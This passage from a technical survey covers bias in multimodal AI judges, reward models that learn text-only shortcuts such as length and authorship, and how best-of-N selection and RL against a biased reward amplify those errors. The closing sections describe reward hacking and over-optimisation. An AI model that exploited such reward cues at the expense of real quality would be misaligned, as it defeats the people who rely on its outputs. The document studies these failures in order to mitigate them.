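In the park-bench example, the judge could produce the right answer but didn't use it. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens. It pairs correct answers with copies that get visual details wrong but keep the reasoning plausible, and also asks each judge the question directly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B misjudged 30.5% of the pairs. In 14.0% of all pairs it also got the direct question wrong, so it had probably misread the image. In the other 16.4% it answered the direct question correctly but still failed to prefer the correct answer. Some of those direct answers may have been lucky guesses, but better image perception alone would probably not fix all of these errors.

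Explanations can have a similar effect. Cai and colleagues kept the image, question and answer the same and added a plausible justification for the answer. On average, the share of wrong answers that judges rejected fell by 12.7 points, to 29.7%. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the share by 13.8 points. Vague, irrelevant filler made judges slightly stricter, so the drop apparently came from the support for the answer rather than the extra words.

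Justifications also made the judges less likely to reject correct answers, reducing the rate from 23.3% to 12.6%. The judges became more willing to accept any answer, but not clearly better or worse at telling right from wrong. This matters less in a preference pair if both answers come with an explanation, since a boost to both scores leaves their order unchanged. It matters more when only one answer has an explanation, as when "four o'clock, because the short hand points at the four" competes with a bare "11:20".

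Two newer judges went against the trend, rejecting more wrong answers with justifications than without. The share rose from 61.5% to 67.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 28.1% to 38.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, though Luna became more lenient on a separate dataset. Better judges will help future datasets, but the public ones described earlier have labels from GPT-4V, GPT-4o and open models of the same period.

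### Judging with parts of the input missing

*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tests whether AI judges adjust their scores correctly when the image or question changes. The benchmark has 1,804 samples based on 29 existing benchmarks. Each of 26 judges scored an answer from 1 to 10, then scored the same answer again after a change. Five of the nine types of change remove or replace something the judge needs, such as the image, so the score should fall. The other four should not affect the score.

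If $y$ is the original score and $\hat{y}$ the new one, the two measures are

$$\text{BD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\max(y-\hat{y},\,0)}{y-1}\right], \qquad \text{BC} = \mathbb{E}\left[1-\frac{|y-\hat{y}|}{\max(y-1,\;10-y)}\right]$$

Bias-Deviation (BD) is the drop in score as a share of the largest possible drop, leaving out answers that already scored 1. Bias-Conformity (BC) is 1 when the score doesn't change. An answer that goes from 9 to 7 gets a BD of 0.25 or a BC of 0.75, depending on which kind of change caused the drop. A perfect judge would score close to 1 on every row below.

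| Change to the input | What the score should do | Average over judges |
|---|---|---|
| Black image replaces the real one | Fall | 0.287 |
| Question removed | Fall | 0.317 |
| Black image and no question | Fall | 0.547 |
| Unrelated question | Fall | 0.976 |
| Unrelated image | Fall | 0.516 |
| Caption of the image added to the question | Stay | 0.856 |
| Unrelated image added to a text-only question | Stay | 0.905 |
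| Image flipped, recoloured or otherwise altered without changing its meaning | Stay | 0.835 |
| Question or keyword written on the image | Stay | 0.874 |

Judges almost always detected an answer to the wrong question, which they could do from the text, but they were much worse at detecting a missing or wrong image. When given a black image, the average judge lowered its score by only 29% of the possible drop. Models differed widely on this test, with Gemini 3 Pro scoring 0.912, GPT-5.1 0.192 and GPT-4.1 mini 0.049. The 72-billion-parameter LLaVA-Critic scored only 0.147, even though it was trained specifically as a judge.

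Arguably, no score is right for an answer about a black square, so Lee and colleagues repeated the tests with three judges that could decline to give a score. GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL-8B declined nearly half the time when an input was missing, so requiring a score had made them look worse than they were. When they did give a score, they still lowered it too little. Instructions to inspect the question, image and answer in turn raised the average over all nine tests from 0.612 to 0.645 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.660 to 0.726 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

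These tests score one answer at a time, and nobody labels preference pairs with a black image. The test with unrelated images is the closest to real labelling, since the answer describes something the picture doesn't show. In that test, judges deducted only about half of the possible points.

### Position bias and swapping the order

Some judges tend to prefer the first answer they see, or the last, which is called position bias. Suppose a judge picks the first answer on 20% of pairs regardless of what the answers contain. If the order is random, about half of those labels, or 10% of the dataset, will be wrong, and the errors will behave like the random noise described in the previous section. If the developers always list the same model's answer first, that model wins all of those pairs, and position bias becomes an authorship cue.

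The usual control for position bias is to have the judge compare each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, and to keep the pair only if the same answer wins both times. This removes pairs where the judge just picks whichever answer comes first, but it doubles the number of calls to the judge. When Zhang and colleagues relabelled doubtful pairs for *DT2IT-MRM*, they had several models judge each pair in both orders, took the majority verdict and threw out ties. The alternative is to score each answer in a separate prompt, so that order can't affect the scores. For VLFeedback, Li and colleagues saved money by having GPT-4V rate four answers on all three criteria in a single prompt, so order could still affect the ratings.

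Lee and colleagues ran the swap test on 200 samples and found that sensitivity to order varied widely among five judges. Padding was a bigger problem, as judges often preferred the version of an answer with redundant sentences added. They also tended to give higher scores to their own outputs. Swapping the order removes neither preference. A judge that always picks the padded answer, for example, will pick it in either position and pass the swap test perfectly.

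### Correcting the answers before comparing them

Zou and colleagues propose a procedure called BIRCH to counter informativeness bias without training. The judge first checks both candidate answers against the image. It corrects errors, removes claims that the image can't support, and merges the two corrected answers into one. If an answer calls a plane a Boeing 747 but the image doesn't show which type of aircraft it is, the merged answer says "a commercial airliner". The judge then compares the original answers with the merged one.

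The judge could instead write its own answer and compare the candidates with that. When Zou and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 48.9 points, but overall accuracy also fell, from 66.5% to 65.1%, because the judge started to reject true details that its own answer didn't mention. BIRCH avoids this by building the reference answer from the candidates, so that it covers the details they contain.

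With BIRCH, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 75.8% on MLLM-as-a-Judge and from 61.1% to 67.0% on VL-RewardBench. Its informativeness bias on MLLM-as-a-Judge fell to 44.8 points. Weaker judges gained less, probably because they were worse at correcting the answers. LLaVA-1.6-34B, for example, gained about 2.6 points. The extra step raised the time per pair from 3.87 to 7.47 seconds for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B on one A100 GPU.

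Even with BIRCH, GPT-4o was right only 45.3% of the time when the better answer contained less information. In one failure, the correct number of likes on a chart was 5,200 million, but the fuller answer gave 5.2 million. The judge copied the wrong figure into its reference and marked the correct answer down for not matching it.

### What checks of the labels themselves show

These studies measured bias in judges and not in datasets, so we can only infer from how similar judges behave that VLFeedback or the Skywork-VL Reward data contains informativeness bias. The inference is fairly direct for Skywork-VL Reward, whose developers used GPT-4o, which had one of the largest measured biases. It is weaker for VLFeedback because Zou and colleagues did not test its judge, GPT-4V.

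Direct checks of GPT-4V's labels have used small samples. The 76% agreement with people on VLFeedback came from 200 pairs, so its margin of error is about 6 points either way. On another 200 pairs, from prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, GPT-4V agreed with people 71% of the time and people agreed with one another 69% of the time. An earlier version of the project, *Silkie* (2023), reported 83.1% agreement on 100 pairs. With samples this small, the gap between 76% and 83.1% could be due to chance.

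Agreement rates also can't show whether a judge tends to favour one kind of answer when it disagrees with people. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, a judge that always picked the fuller answer would agree with people about 68% of the time. A more useful check would split the disagreements by which answer was fuller, but none of these three does. Li and colleagues looked at individual disagreements and found cases where GPT-4V misread the image or gave conflicting reasons. They also warned that GPT-4V might favour wordy but inaccurate answers.

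GPT-4V's scores for helpfulness and for faithfulness to the image had very similar distributions, and Li and colleagues thought that an answer's apparent helpfulness had probably influenced its faithfulness score. Averaging the ratings can also favor a detailed but partly wrong answer, even when the judge has lowered its faithfulness score for the error. If such an answer gets 5 for helpfulness, 3 for faithfulness and 5 for ethics, its average is 4.33. A plain, accurate answer with 3, 5 and 4 averages 4.0 and becomes the rejected one.

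However, GPT-4V's labels reflect more than a preference for longer answers. Li and colleagues trained Qwen-VL-Chat, a 7-billion-parameter model, on VLFeedback answers, marking the longest one as chosen regardless of GPT-4V's ratings. The model's score on the perception part of MME, a test of visual recognition, fell from 1439.1 to 1333.5. Training on GPT-4V's labels from the same starting point raised the score to 1539.6.

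## What reward models learn from biased pairs

The Bradley–Terry loss trains a reward model to give higher scores for any feature that is more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones, whether that is length, bullet points or a correct reading of a clock. The size of the increase depends on how often the feature appears in each group.

### The score as a ratio

In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) derived the score that would minimise this loss under ideal conditions. Leaving out a scaling constant, it is

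$$s^*(x,y) = \log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{\bar q(y \mid x)} + C$$

As before, $x$ is the image and question together, $y$ is an answer, $p$ is the probability that $y$ appears as a chosen answer, $\bar q$ is the probability that it appears as a rejected one, and $C$ is a constant. An answer that is twice as common among chosen answers as among rejected ones scores $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ higher than an answer that is equally common in both, whatever the reason for the imbalance.

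The proof takes two answers at a time. If training draws chosen and rejected answers independently, answer A comes up as the winner against B with probability $p(A)\,\bar q(B)$, and B as the winner against A with probability $p(B)\,\bar q(A)$. The loss on these comparisons is lowest when the score gap equals the logarithm of the ratio:

$$s(A)-s(B)=\log\frac{p(A)\,\bar q(B)}{p(B)\,\bar q(A)}=\log\frac{p(A)}{\bar q(A)}-\log\frac{p(B)}{\bar q(B)}$$

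Scoring every answer by $\log(p/\bar q)$ produces the right gap for all pairs at once.

Real training only partly meets the assumptions. The model must be able to give any answer any score, and must have enough data for the probabilities to be exact. Every answer that can be chosen must also have some chance of being rejected, and vice versa, or the ideal gap becomes infinite. The two answers in a comparison must be independent. Li and colleagues compared each chosen answer with all eight rejected answers in its batch, so seven of every eight comparisons met this last condition.

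Most preference datasets don't meet this independence condition. In POVID the rejected answer is an edit of the chosen one, and in VLFeedback a judge picks the winner by comparing the two. The ideal gap then depends on how often A beats B when the two are compared, so the ratio is a better guide to the direction of a bias than to its size. Li and colleagues give an example with two possible answers, where chosen answers are A 80% of the time and an edit always turns one answer into the other. If all comparisons are independent, the ideal gap is $\log 16 \approx 2.8$. If one comparison in eight is between an answer and its own edit, the gap drops to $\log 11 \approx 2.4$.

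A real reward model can't give every answer its own score either. It has to score answers by their features, and Li and colleagues worked out what happens in a simple case. They froze a Qwen3-VL model and trained only one layer of weights, $w$, on its internal features. Again leaving out the scaling constant, the best weights satisfy

$$w^* = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\big(1-\sigma(w^{*\top}d)\big)\,d\big]$$

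Here $d$ is the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. The learned weights are an average of the differences between chosen and rejected answers, in which the pairs that the model still gets wrong count most. (The equation describes ordinary gradient descent. AdamW, the optimiser in their experiments, can settle on somewhat different weights.)

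By the same reasoning, a reward model can fail to learn to penalize wrong details. If each rejected answer is a caption of some other photograph, the ratio measures how well a caption's topic matches the image. Any caption about a street then scores well for a street photograph, even if it gets the time on the clock wrong. When Li and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on pairs like these, it picked the chosen caption in 99% of held-out pairs but scored only 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, no better than the untrained model.

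### A reward model that learned who wrote the caption

A reward model trained with human-written captions as the chosen answers can do worse than chance. Li and colleagues paired a human caption, labelled chosen, with the policy's caption of the same image, labelled rejected. The resulting reward model scored 36.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, where guessing would give about 50%.

An irrelevant cue would have left the reward model's accuracy near 50%, so the cue it used must have favored the worse answers. The researchers concluded that the model had learned to tell human-written answers from model-written ones. Models wrote both answers in the benchmark pairs, and the answers with more "human" features were more often the worse ones.

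The researchers also had the reward model pick the best of 16 captions in four tests, using two image sets and two policy sizes. In every test, its picks mentioned an object missing from the image more often than randomly picked captions did, by 0.8 to 5.2 percentage points. Each test had 500 images, so the smallest gap could be due to chance. A reward model trained the same way on the policy's captions and edited copies of them scored 68.9% on the benchmark, so the training method was not at fault. Both results come from single runs with one trained layer on a small frozen model, and a fully trained reward model might use the authorship cue differently.

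### Length against correctness

Real datasets usually mix useful and misleading cues. In an invented example, 70% of chosen answers and 30% of rejected answers are long, while 80% of chosen answers and 40% of rejected answers are correct. Length and correctness are independent within each group, and chosen and rejected answers are paired at random.

The chosen answer is long and the rejected one short in $0.7 \times 0.7 = 49\%$ of pairs, and the reverse happens in $0.3 \times 0.3 = 9\%$. The best bonus for length is therefore $\ln(0.49/0.09) \approx 1.69$. The chosen answer is correct and the rejected one incorrect in $0.8 \times 0.6 = 48\%$ of pairs, and the reverse happens in $0.2 \times 0.4 = 8\%$, so the best bonus for correctness is $\ln(0.48/0.08) \approx 1.79$.

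| Answer | Share of chosen answers | Share of rejected answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and correct | 56% | 12% | 3.49 |
| Short and correct | 24% | 28% | 1.79 |
| Long and wrong | 14% | 18% | 1.69 |
| Short and wrong | 6% | 42% | 0 |

The reward model scores a short correct answer only 0.10 points higher than a long wrong one, which corresponds to a predicted 52% chance that the short answer is better.

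The example so far assumes that the reward model always identifies correct answers. If it instead misjudges one answer in five because it misreads the image, its judgments are less informative, and the best bonus for an answer that looks correct falls to about 0.99. The length bonus stays at 1.69 because length is easy to measure. A long wrong answer then scores 0.70 points higher than a short correct one, even when the model has judged both of them correctly.

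An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem. If ties count as half, the model with perfect judgement picks the chosen answer in 78.8% of pairs from this dataset, whereas a model that used only correctness would score 70%. On a second dataset with the same correctness rates, but where 30% of chosen and 70% of rejected answers are long, the first model's accuracy drops to 61.2%, while the second would still score 70%.

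### Testing reward models on other datasets

Li and colleagues ran this kind of test on real data in *The Devil Is in the Details*. They trained three reward models from InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, using VLFeedback for one, POVID for another and RLHF-V for the third. They then tested each model on held-out pairs from all three datasets, with no image shared between training and test data. The table shows how often each model scored the chosen answer above the rejected one.

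| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V | Average on the other two datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% | 79.3% |
| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% | 53.9% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% | 71.3% |

Accuracy averaged 91.4% in-distribution and 68.1% out-of-distribution. The model trained on POVID scored 100% on its own test set and 47.8% on RLHF-V. The RLHF-V test set has only 400 pairs, so 47.8% is consistent with guessing.

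Testing a reward model on a different dataset from the one it was trained on doesn't always lower its accuracy. The model trained on VLFeedback did slightly better on POVID than on VLFeedback's own test pairs, probably because POVID's planted errors are easy to spot. The model trained on POVID, however, did poorly on VLFeedback.

VLFeedback is also by far the largest of the three datasets, which might explain why the model trained on it transfers best. To test this, Li and colleagues cut its training set from about 79,000 questions to 3,000, and out-of-distribution accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 78.8%. VLFeedback has almost five pairs per question, so the smaller set would still have contained roughly 14,500 pairs. The comparison with POVID is therefore fairer than the one with RLHF-V, because POVID has 16,336 pairs and RLHF-V has only 5,265.

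Larger reward models did better overall, but in the worst case, models trained on POVID and tested on RLHF-V did poorly at 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

The transfer test alone can't show that misleading cues cause the drop in accuracy. Li and colleagues assume that the preferred answers in all three datasets were chosen for being faithful and helpful. If GPT-4V and the RLHF-V annotators judged answers by different criteria, a model that had learned GPT-4V's preferences perfectly would still lose accuracy on RLHF-V.

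### Removing the images

Li and colleagues removed the images during training, testing or both to find out how much of the models' accuracy came from the text. They tested each model on the dataset it was trained on.

| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% | – |
| No | No | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% | 1.2 points |
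| No | Yes | 86.2% | 99.8% | 84.0% | 1.4 points |
| Yes | No | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% | 2.8 points |

A reward model that never saw an image was almost as accurate as one that always did. The bottom row is more relevant to reward models in actual use because the models in it were trained with images and could have learned to depend on them. They lost only 2.8 points on average when tested without images.

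Raw percentages can flatter a model that works without the image, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for this in tests of vision-language models by subtracting the chance rate:

$$\rho_{\text{blind}} = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}$$

Here $a_{\text{blind}}$ and $a_{\text{image}}$ are the accuracies without and with the image, and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing. The correction can make a large difference. Without images, a 3-billion-parameter model kept 83% of its raw accuracy on BLINK and 85% on MathVerse, but after the correction the shares were 27% and 66%.

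The correction, with $c = 50\%$, makes little difference for the reward models. Models trained and tested without images kept 95% of the above-chance accuracy on VLFeedback, 99% on POVID and 96% on RLHF-V. Those trained with images and tested without them kept between 88% and 98%.

The text-only reward models did much worse on the other two datasets, so they had learned text-only shortcuts, not just general signs of a good answer. The length-balanced tests described earlier indicate that these shortcuts involve much more than length.

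As with the AI judges in the previous section, this shows only that the text is enough to predict most labels, not that the models ignore the image.

Some of what a reward model learns from text is also useful. In *BaseReward*, Zhang and colleagues found that adding text-only preference data improved their multimodal reward models, presumably because skills such as spotting a muddled argument carry over. Background knowledge helps too. *Same Reward, Different Skills* reports that, without the images, Gemma-3 kept about three quarters of its accuracy on a set of open-ended questions and InternVL3-9B kept about half.

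### Shortcut-Failure Degradation

If a multimodal reward model relies on text-only shortcuts, it should fail on the same pairs as a text-only reward model. Li and colleagues measure this with Shortcut-Failure Degradation (SFD). They train a text-only reward model on the same pairs, from the same starting weights, and run it on an out-of-distribution test set. SFD compares the multimodal model's accuracy on the pairs that the text-only model gets right and on those it gets wrong:

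$$\text{SFD} = \text{Acc}_{\text{text-only right}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{text-only wrong}}$$

If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, SFD would be zero. Across the six out-of-distribution tests, SFD ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points, with a mean of 39.5.

Suppose, for illustration, that the text-only model is right on 60% of the pairs. With an overall accuracy of 68.1% and an SFD of 39.5 points, the multimodal model would then be right on 83.9% of the pairs that the text-only model gets right and 44.4% of the pairs that the text-only model gets wrong.

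Two models can also fail on the same pairs because those pairs are hard or mislabelled. In an appendix, Li and colleagues argue that SFD isolates reliance on text from other weaknesses, and they compare it with worst-group accuracy, a model's accuracy on the group of examples where it does worst. But researchers usually define those groups by a known attribute, such as the background of a photograph, whereas SFD groups pairs by whether another model gets them wrong. Hard and mislabelled pairs will be more common among the pairs that model gets wrong, and the appendix does not control for them.

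Random labelling errors probably explain only a small part of the gap. No model can predict them, so the in-distribution accuracies of 87.1% and 87.0% mean that at most about 13% of the VLFeedback and RLHF-V test labels are random errors. For POVID the share must be close to zero. The model trained on VLFeedback was 69.0% accurate on RLHF-V. If 13% of the RLHF-V labels were wrong, the text-only model was equally accurate, and the two models' other mistakes were unrelated, the label errors would produce an SFD of about 14 points.

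Systematic labelling errors are harder to rule out. On VLFeedback, Li and colleagues found that people agreed with GPT-4V's labels only 76% of the time, yet the reward model predicted 87.1% of them. The reward model may have learned some of GPT-4V's own biases, and a model tested on VLFeedback could be marked wrong for lacking those biases.

Difficulty could explain more. Suppose both models always get the easy pairs right and guess on the hard ones. At 68.1% accuracy each, 36% of the pairs would be easy and SFD would be about 27 points. The text-only model's mistakes would all be on hard pairs, where the multimodal model would still be right 50% of the time. But the estimate worked out above is 44.4%, and it stays below 50% as long as the text-only model is right on more than about 46% of pairs. So something else must be pushing both models towards the same wrong answers, such as a shared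 text cue or a pattern in the labels.

This is a rough argument from averages, but another result supports it. When Li and colleagues retrained the reward models with more weight on pairs that are difficult for a text-only model (a later section covers the method), SFD fell in all six tests. The test pairs and their labels had not changed, so some of the original gap must have come from the models' training. A direct control would be to split the same pairs by whether an unrelated model gets them wrong and see how much of the gap remains.

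### Why models learn text cues first

Li and colleagues attribute the shortcuts partly to how hard visual features are to learn. A photograph contains many details, most of them irrelevant to the question, while the relevant cues in an answer are spread over a few dozen words. Models tend to learn the easier textual patterns first.

Once a reward model can tell the two answers apart by their wording, the gradient shrinks, and the model has little chance to learn to use the image. On POVID, a text-only model gets 99.5% of pairs right, so using the image could raise accuracy by at most 0.5 percentage points.

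The design of vision-language models may add to the problem. *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) reviews evidence that the later layers of these models attend little to the image. In one earlier study, discarding half of the image tokens after the second layer barely changed performance. Reward models usually compute their score from the last layer, where little visual information may be left.

Results from *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* fit this explanation but don't confirm it. Li and colleagues got their best results by reading the score from a layer 4 to 12 layers below the top, depending on the model. For the 4-billion-parameter version, this scored 5.8 points higher than using the last layer on the benchmark categories they used to compare models. The lower layers could have been better for reasons unrelated to the image.

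In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li and colleagues gave the reward models more visual detail to test the idea that visual features are hard to learn. InternVL2 cuts an image into patches and encodes each one separately, so a higher limit on the number of patches preserves finer detail. Raising the limit did not change in-distribution accuracy. Out-of-distribution accuracy generally rose and SFD generally fell, except in the model trained on VLFeedback, which already transferred fairly well.

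The improvement was small, and SFD barely changed when the limit rose from 6 patches to 12. More patches make the image easier to read, but the text cues stay in the data and predict the label just as well.

The number of patches is also an imperfect measure of how hard an image is to use. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that accuracy on POPE, a test that asks whether an object is present, barely changes when 75% of the image tokens are randomly removed. Extra patches can't help much when a question needs little visual detail, and when the answer depends on one small detail, such as the short hand of a clock, the model has to attend to the right part of the image.

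Preference training can also weaken visual skills that a model already has. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) studies reward models that score generated images against a written prompt. It found that training Qwen3-2B on human preferences between such images lowered the model's score on tests of visual understanding from 85.4% to 78.4%. On WhatsUp, which tests spatial relations such as "left of" and "under", the model lost 18.0 points. A model trained with a different method avoided most of the loss and predicted preferences equally well.

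### Evidence from newer models

InternVL2 dates from 2024. Several studies from 2026 repeat parts of the experiment, but no later work appears to have repeated all of it on a newer model.

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on Qwen3-VL-8B on single public datasets for *DT2IT-MRM*. The one trained on MM-RLHF, described earlier, did far better on a benchmark drawn from the same data than on VL-RewardBench. A model trained on 317,000 pairs from VLFeedback reached 63.4% accuracy on VL-RewardBench and 81.8% on the MM-RLHF benchmark, while one trained on the same number of pairs from their own dataset reached 77.9% and 80.6%. Training data therefore still strongly affects how well a newer model transfers, but they trained no text-only models, so shortcuts are only one possible reason.

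The same data can also teach different models opposite cues. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL reward models of several sizes to prefer original captions to altered copies, most of which were the same length as the original. The 2-billion-parameter model tended to score longer answers lower (a correlation of −0.57), while the 8-billion-parameter model tended to score them higher (+0.44). On one part of Multimodal RewardBench where length predicts the label, a 2-billion-parameter model reached 99.8% accuracy and an 8-billion-parameter model 18.7%. Measuring a cue in the data is therefore not enough to predict how it will affect a particular reward model's scores.

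*Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match in video to the text-only experiments. It examines EmoPrefer, a dataset in which people choose the better of two descriptions of the emotions in a clip. Seven AI systems wrote the descriptions, and each pair in the newer version of the dataset compares two different systems. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model using only the length of each description and which system wrote it. It scored 65.8 on a measure similar to accuracy. A Qwen2.5-7B judge trained on the text of the descriptions scored 66.5, and a Qwen2.5-Omni-7B judge that also received video and audio scored 66.8.

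The trained judges weren't given the name of the system that wrote each description, but they could have identified it from the style, since a simple word-count classifier did so 99.5% of the time. The systems' win rates ranged from 32% to 79%.

To separate this cue from the content, Yang and colleagues looked at the 552 of the 1,625 pairs in which people preferred the description from the system that usually does worse. Trained judges chose the other system's description in 63% to 80% of these pairs. Guessing would be wrong about half the time, so difficulty alone would not explain these errors.

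Mislabelled pairs could account for part of this result. Only one person labelled each pair, so selecting the pairs that go against the usual winner also selects many labelling mistakes. Some of the bias was present before training on these pairs, when Qwen2.5-Omni-7B already picked the usual winner 64% of the time. The model may have learned similar preferences from earlier data.

Kumar and colleagues found that the accuracy of one newer model, an untrained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B judge, fell to near chance when they gave it blank images or images from other examples. This does not establish that the shortcuts come from preference training rather than the underlying model, because the test included image-editing tasks. The answers in those tasks are themselves images, so blanking the images also removed what the judge was supposed to compare.

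## What happens when a policy is optimised against a biased reward

A reward model's errors do harm only when its scores are used. Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning both use them to favour high-scoring answers, which include the ones that the reward model overrates most.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between the true objective and the reward model's score the proxy gap. Early in training, a higher score usually means a better answer. Stronger optimisation moves the policy towards kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score is a poorer guide to quality. Over-optimisation means raising the score past the point where quality starts to fall.

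### How the optimum enlarges a small error

The policy that best satisfies the KL-penalised objective described earlier is the starting model with each answer's probability reweighted:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check that this is the optimum, solve the equation for $r$ and put the result into the objective. It becomes

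$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models match, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

In the invented dataset from the previous section, the reward model scored a short correct answer at 1.79 and a long wrong one at 1.69. If the starting model gives these two answers equally often and $\beta = 0.5$, the formula multiplies the probability of the short correct answer by about 36 and that of the long wrong one by about 30, before normalisation. The wrong answer therefore keeps about 45% of the probability. Without the length bonus, it would score 0 and keep about 3%. The reward model still ranks the two answers correctly, but the bonus removes nearly all of the reward gap that would have made the wrong answer rare.

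The result is worse when the reward model misreads one answer in five. The long wrong answer then scores 0.70 points higher than the short correct one. The table shows the probability that the optimal policy assigns to the wrong answer for three values of $\beta$.

| Reward model | Wrong answer's score minus correct answer's | $\beta = 2$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No length bonus, perfect judgement | −1.79 | 29% | 3% | almost 0% |
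| Length bonus, perfect judgement | −0.10 | 49% | 45% | 27% |
| Length bonus, misjudges one answer in five | +0.70 | 59% | 80% | 99.9% |

A smaller $\beta$ strengthens whatever order the scores give, right or wrong.

Under ideal conditions, an answer's Bradley–Terry score is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among chosen answers to its frequency among rejected ones. The formula multiplies the answer's weight by that ratio raised to the power $1/\beta$. A ratio of 2 therefore multiplies the weight by 4 at $\beta = 0.5$ and by 1,024 at $\beta = 0.1$.

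In RLHF-V, the chosen answer is the longer one in 67.8% of pairs. Suppose a reward model trained on these pairs scores answers only by which of the two is longer, and a policy starts out writing each equally often. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy writes the longer answer 67.8% of the time, exactly the share in the dataset. When $\beta$ is below 1, the policy exaggerates the preference in the data, writing the longer answer 82% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$ and 99.9% at $\beta = 0.1$.

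Real training usually stops well short of the optimum. Values of $\beta$ also can't be compared between reward models, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Most policies can also write more than two answers. Suppose the starting model's answers are 45% short and correct, 45% long and wrong, 5% long and correct, and 5% short and wrong. With the length bonus, perfect judgement and $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy gives a long correct answer 64% of the time and a wrong answer 16% of the time. The length bonus therefore does less damage when the policy can write answers that are both long and correct, though 16% is still far above the 3% without the bonus.

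GRPO can also enlarge small errors because its standard form divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If seven of eight correct answers about the clock score 1.0 and the eighth, a longer one, scores 1.1, the longer answer gets a standardised score of about 2.6, the same as if it had scored 7.0. When all the answers in a group are equally correct, even a tiny length bonus determines which way the policy moves.

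### When selection makes answers worse

Best-of-N has no $\beta$ and uses only the order of the scores. It can make an answer at most N times more probable, because the answer must be sampled first, but it can still do plenty of harm. In the two-answer example, best-of-N with the reward model that misjudges one answer in five returns the long wrong answer whenever it is sampled, which happens 75% of the time with N = 2 and 94% with N = 4.

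Not every scoring error makes selection harmful. Write the score as $s = q + e$, where $q$ is the answer's true quality and $e$ is the reward model's error. If both follow a joint normal distribution over the sampled answers, the expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \mu_q + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Cov}(q,e)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)}\,(s - \mu_s)$$

where $\mu_q$ and $\mu_s$ are the averages. When the errors are unrelated to quality, the fraction is positive, so a higher score still means a better answer on average. If the errors vary as much as quality does, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality.

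Selection lowers quality only when the fraction is negative, which requires the reward model to overrate worse answers by a lot. Suppose the errors have twice the standard deviation of quality and a correlation of −0.75 with it. Quality then falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point of score. A length bonus could have this effect if a model's longer answers contain more mistakes. Random labelling noise could not cause it, which is another reason such noise matters less than systematic bias.

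### Best-of-64 with reward models from three datasets

Li and colleagues tested selection directly in *The Devil Is in the Details*. InternVL2-8B generated 64 answers to each question, and a reward model selected one. They used the reward models trained on VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V, each in a standard and a "shortcut-aware" version. The shortcut-aware training gave more weight to pairs that are hard to judge from the text alone.

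The evaluation used three benchmarks. MM-Vet covers skills such as recognising objects, reading text and applying knowledge, LLaVA-Bench tests helpfulness and complex reasoning, and MMHal-V tests for hallucinations. GPT-4o graded all the answers.

| Reward model's training data | Version | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | – | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback | Standard | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
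| VLFeedback | Shortcut-aware | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID | Standard | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID | Shortcut-aware | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V | Standard | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V | Shortcut-aware | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

Using the standard VLFeedback reward model to choose among 64 sampled answers raised scores on all three benchmarks, compared with unselected answers. The standard POVID model lowered the LLaVA-Bench score by 3.7 points, and the standard RLHF-V model lowered the MM-Vet score by 3.5. Every shortcut-aware model scored higher than both its standard version and the unselected answers on every benchmark.

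All six reward models improved the hallucination score, including the two that made other results worse. This makes sense because POVID and RLHF-V both target hallucinations. A reward model can learn what its dataset was designed for and still give misleading rewards on other questions.

Accuracy on other preference datasets predicted these results poorly. The standard POVID model averaged 53.9% out-of-distribution, against 71.3% for the RLHF-V model, yet the POVID model raised the MM-Vet score by 3.3 points while the RLHF-V model lowered it. Pairwise accuracy counts errors anywhere in the ranking, whereas best-of-64 selection depends only on which answer ranks first.

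The results come without error bars, so no single number deserves much weight.

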